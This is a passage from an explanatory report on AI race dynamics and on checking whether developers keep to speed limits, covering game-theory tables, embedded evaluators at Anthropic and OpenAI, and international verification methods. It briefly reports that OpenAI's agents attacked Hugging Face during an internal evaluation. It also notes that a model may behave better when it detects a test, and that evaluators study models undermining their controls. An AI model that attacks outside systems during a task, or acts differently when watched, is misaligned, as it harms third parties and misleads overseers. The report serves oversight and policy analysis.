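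| Two teams: risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row of the table, but competitors who know about themselves can raise or lower the risk by also learning about their rival. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager describe two opposing effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Rivals who discover that they are close compete harder, while those who discover a wide gap can relax. Both effects appear in the second row, where the leader takes full precautions in the 25% of races in which it is at least 0.5 ahead, and runs a risk of 80% or more in the 19% in which its lead is below 0.1.

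Frontier AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so publishing exactly who is ahead could well make their race more dangerous.

### Hiding a sprint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm's newest technology stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys it. Suppose two firms are level and keep to the safe pace, g = 0.5, until one secretly switches to full speed. That firm gains half a month on its rival every month. With a lag of one year, it is six months ahead when the rival sees the first sign. The rival then races too, but it never catches up because neither firm can exceed full speed.

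Whether cheating pays depends on the length of the lag. With the same numbers as before (a = 0.30, b = 0.20 and r = 0.15), pacing is worth 10 times a firm's initial annual profit. If the hazard above the safety line is a constant h, cheating with a lag of L years is worth

(1 − exp(−kL))/k + exp(−kL)/m, where k = h − 0.05 and m = h + 0.05.

The first term is the value of the cheating firm's profits while its rival still keeps to the safe pace, and the second is their value once both firms race. Setting the total equal to 10 gives the longest lag at which neither firm gains by cheating.

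| Hazard above the safety line | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 12 months |
| 8% | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms are only just worried enough to pace. Openness does not guarantee caution, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that cannot restart once they stop. They find that poor information about whether a rival has stopped can produce a war of attrition, in which each firm continues in the hope that the other will stop first.

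The version with a lag also assumes that a hidden model harms nobody until its owner deploys it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a real sprint could endanger other people before they knew the sprint was happening.

### Conduct without position

The two models reach different conclusions partly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. A team that learns its rival's capability can adjust its own safety level, but it cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose repeatedly, so each can respond to a change in the other's speed if it notices soon enough.

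The information is also different. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn their position in the race, whereas firms that are pacing need to know whether the other has kept to the agreed speed. An outside assessor could report this without revealing much about a company's position, for example by confirming that the company has not started a training run. This is harder for a limit on capability, such as those Amodei and OpenAI propose, because the assessor has to measure capability to enforce it. The assessor could still keep the measurement private and publish only whether the company was within the limit.

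Monitoring rivals can start a race if it produces false reports. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. That reaction can deter a breach, but a false report can also trigger it. Suppose monitors watch two companies and wrongly accuse each of them in 2% of quarters. The chance of at least one false accusation in five years is 55%. If the companies respond to any accusation by racing forever, their agreement will probably collapse before the five years are up, so they need time to investigate before they retaliate.

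### What somebody could check

A speed limit needs evidence about what happens inside a developer, and different activities leave different traces.

| Activity | What outsiders can see | What an assessor inside could examine | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Very little | Chip schedules, budgets, staff assignments | A large run divided into smaller ones |
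| Computing power used | Approximate size of data centres | Records of chip use | Chips rented elsewhere under another name |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Almost nothing | Usage logs, interviews | Capability work described as safety work |
| Safety tests | What the company publishes | Methods, full results, repeat tests | A model that behaves better when it detects a test |

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Assessors also learn little from these tests about whether the company monitors its internal systems properly.

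METR had somewhat better access when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025. Anthropic gave METR some unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. But an assessor who sees only the documents a company selects has to trust the selection. Amodei admitted that Anthropic's own long safety reports have the same weakness, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

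### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the remedy and committed Anthropic to giving an outside team continuing, employee-like access. The team could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Altman called it "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

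Anthropic began giving outside evaluators internal access in October, starting with a team of six from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

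METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

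OpenAI's first arrangements, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, another research organisation, has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

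Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction or refusal limits its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that these terms do not meet Altman's promise.

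The details support him. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

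### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators station inside large banks. Both work where the information is, because a bank or an AI developer knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic reports that Anthropic concedes the comparison is imperfect.

A large American bank can't choose, turn away or dismiss its government examiners. Regulators can order it to change its practices and fine it if it doesn't. Anthropic chose METR and admitted it voluntarily. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can therefore revoke any authority METR has. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

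An evaluator's independence may depend less on who pays it than on whether the company it assesses can dismiss it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing its place at Anthropic. Banks pay for much of their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, and a bank can't withhold them from an examiner it dislikes. An industry levy could fund AI evaluators in the same way, with a public agency assigning them to companies.

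Even supervisors with legal powers can see a problem and fail to stop it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on publishing its findings and on others acting on them.

### What the evaluators could and could not detect

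Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, since they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His objection is stronger for breaches that appear in few records. Suppose a company has 100,000 relevant records and the evaluators read 500 at random. If a breach appears in 1,000 records, they have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of those records. If it appears in only ten, the chance is 5%.

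METR's team at Anthropic would probably notice a secret frontier training run, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks and involve many employees. The team should also be able to confirm when the delayed pretraining run begins. It would have much more trouble verifying Anthropic's 14-day wait, because a few researchers could use the new model for capability work and call it safety work. Without access to the models' architecture, the team might also miss a discovery that lets the company make faster progress with the same chips.

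OpenAI's assessors are less likely to detect a sprint. Their published assignments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not the speed of development. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, so a company could hide something by waiting until they left. METR might see signs of faster development in its work on the largest training run, but its assignment is less extensive than the assessment it proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

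The investigation after the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this work is even when a company cooperates. Mother Jones reports that the three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

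Rivals also need to learn of a breach quickly. If evaluators take nine months to publish a report but the company releases the model after six, its rivals learn about the sprint from the product, and the report comes too late to deter it. Prompt notices that a company has exceeded an agreed limit would do more for pacing than a thorough annual report. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests embedded evaluators for this purpose, but neither company has announced such notices.

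### What the United States and China agreed

In September 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported the American name for the talks and that another exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

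The channel could help if one government learned about a dangerous accident that the other had not noticed, since an accident can raise both sides' estimates of the hazard. But it gives neither side a way to see whether the other is developing AI more slowly, and neither has promised to slow down. In November Amodei praised the channel, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies. China has little reason to accept a limit designed to keep it behind, so the lead would be part of any negotiation.

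### What a speed limit across borders would require

To verify a speed limit, two states would have to find each other's chips, establish what they were being used for and gain some confidence that no others were hidden. They would also need a way to account for better training methods.

The size of a forbidden project largely determines how easily a state could hide it. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 320,000 such chips for 90 days and use hundreds of megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would take about 320 chips over the same period, and these would fit in an ordinary building.

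Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how declared chips are used. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of part of the model it was training. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and ask the developer to prove which training run had produced the copies. If 1% of the chips had saved a copy from a forbidden run, checking 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however many chips there were in total. This method would miss undeclared chips, so Shavit also proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards.

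| Method | What it could show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Location and approximate size of large data centres | Usable now |
| Factory and sales records | How many chips each country has | Partly usable; smuggling and old sales leave gaps |
| Timed signals between a chip and a trusted server | Roughly where the chip is | Software exists, but a state might defeat it |
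| Records saved by the chips | Which training runs used them | Research proposal |
| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Early development |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | Familiar from arms control, but dependent on access |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine several such methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They also warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

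Under a complete halt, inspectors could turn off or seal some chips, but under a speed limit they would have to account for how the developer uses all of them. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model in this stage of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

States have sometimes solved such problems by limiting things that each side could observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could count only the launchers. An AI agreement could likewise begin by limiting the size of the largest data centres. Such a limit would leave much of the danger in place, just as the 1972 agreement left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

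### Whether a rival state would cheat

A government can hide a project more easily than a company can. It can order employees to keep silent, refuse entry to inspectors and give the work to its military, and no court can reliably punish it afterwards. If the first superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, a government might risk discovery for even a small chance of success. Each side could also cheat mainly because it expected the other to. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a state may sign a treaty and break it on a vast scale.

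Some people think fear of disaster is enough, because a state would not secretly build something likely to destroy it. Under the assumptions described earlier, this is correct in Roussel and colleagues' model if losing control would be more than about 8.9 times as bad as winning safely would be good. Each state then pauses without needing to know what the other is doing. But states in the model can only pause completely or race, so the model does not show that fear would keep a state to an intermediate speed limit, where it could cheat a little at a time.

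Both arguments depend on what each government believes about the danger. In the earlier payoff table with L = 12, A stays careful even if B is cheating, so A does not need inspections. With L = 3, A gains by being reckless even if inspectors prove that B is careful, so information without penalties does not help. Inspection matters most between these cases. With L = 7, A stays careful only if it thinks B is at least 43% likely to be careful. Suppose A's estimate starts at 30%, and inspectors always clear a careful state but catch a reckless one only 60% of the time. A clean inspection then raises A's estimate to 52%, which is enough. With L = 5.5, A's estimate has to reach 82%. For a clean inspection to raise it that far from 30%, inspectors would have to catch more than 90% of reckless states.

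Imperfect verification could therefore support an agreement between governments that already fear the technology, but it would not persuade a government that thinks the danger is small. Such a government might respond to threats instead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites proposals by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang and by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres.

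That threat also requires good information. A state that can't find a secret project can't sabotage it, and one that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a forbidden project might start a war. Governments that expected such attacks would have a reason to disperse their chips or put them underground, making them harder for inspectors to find.
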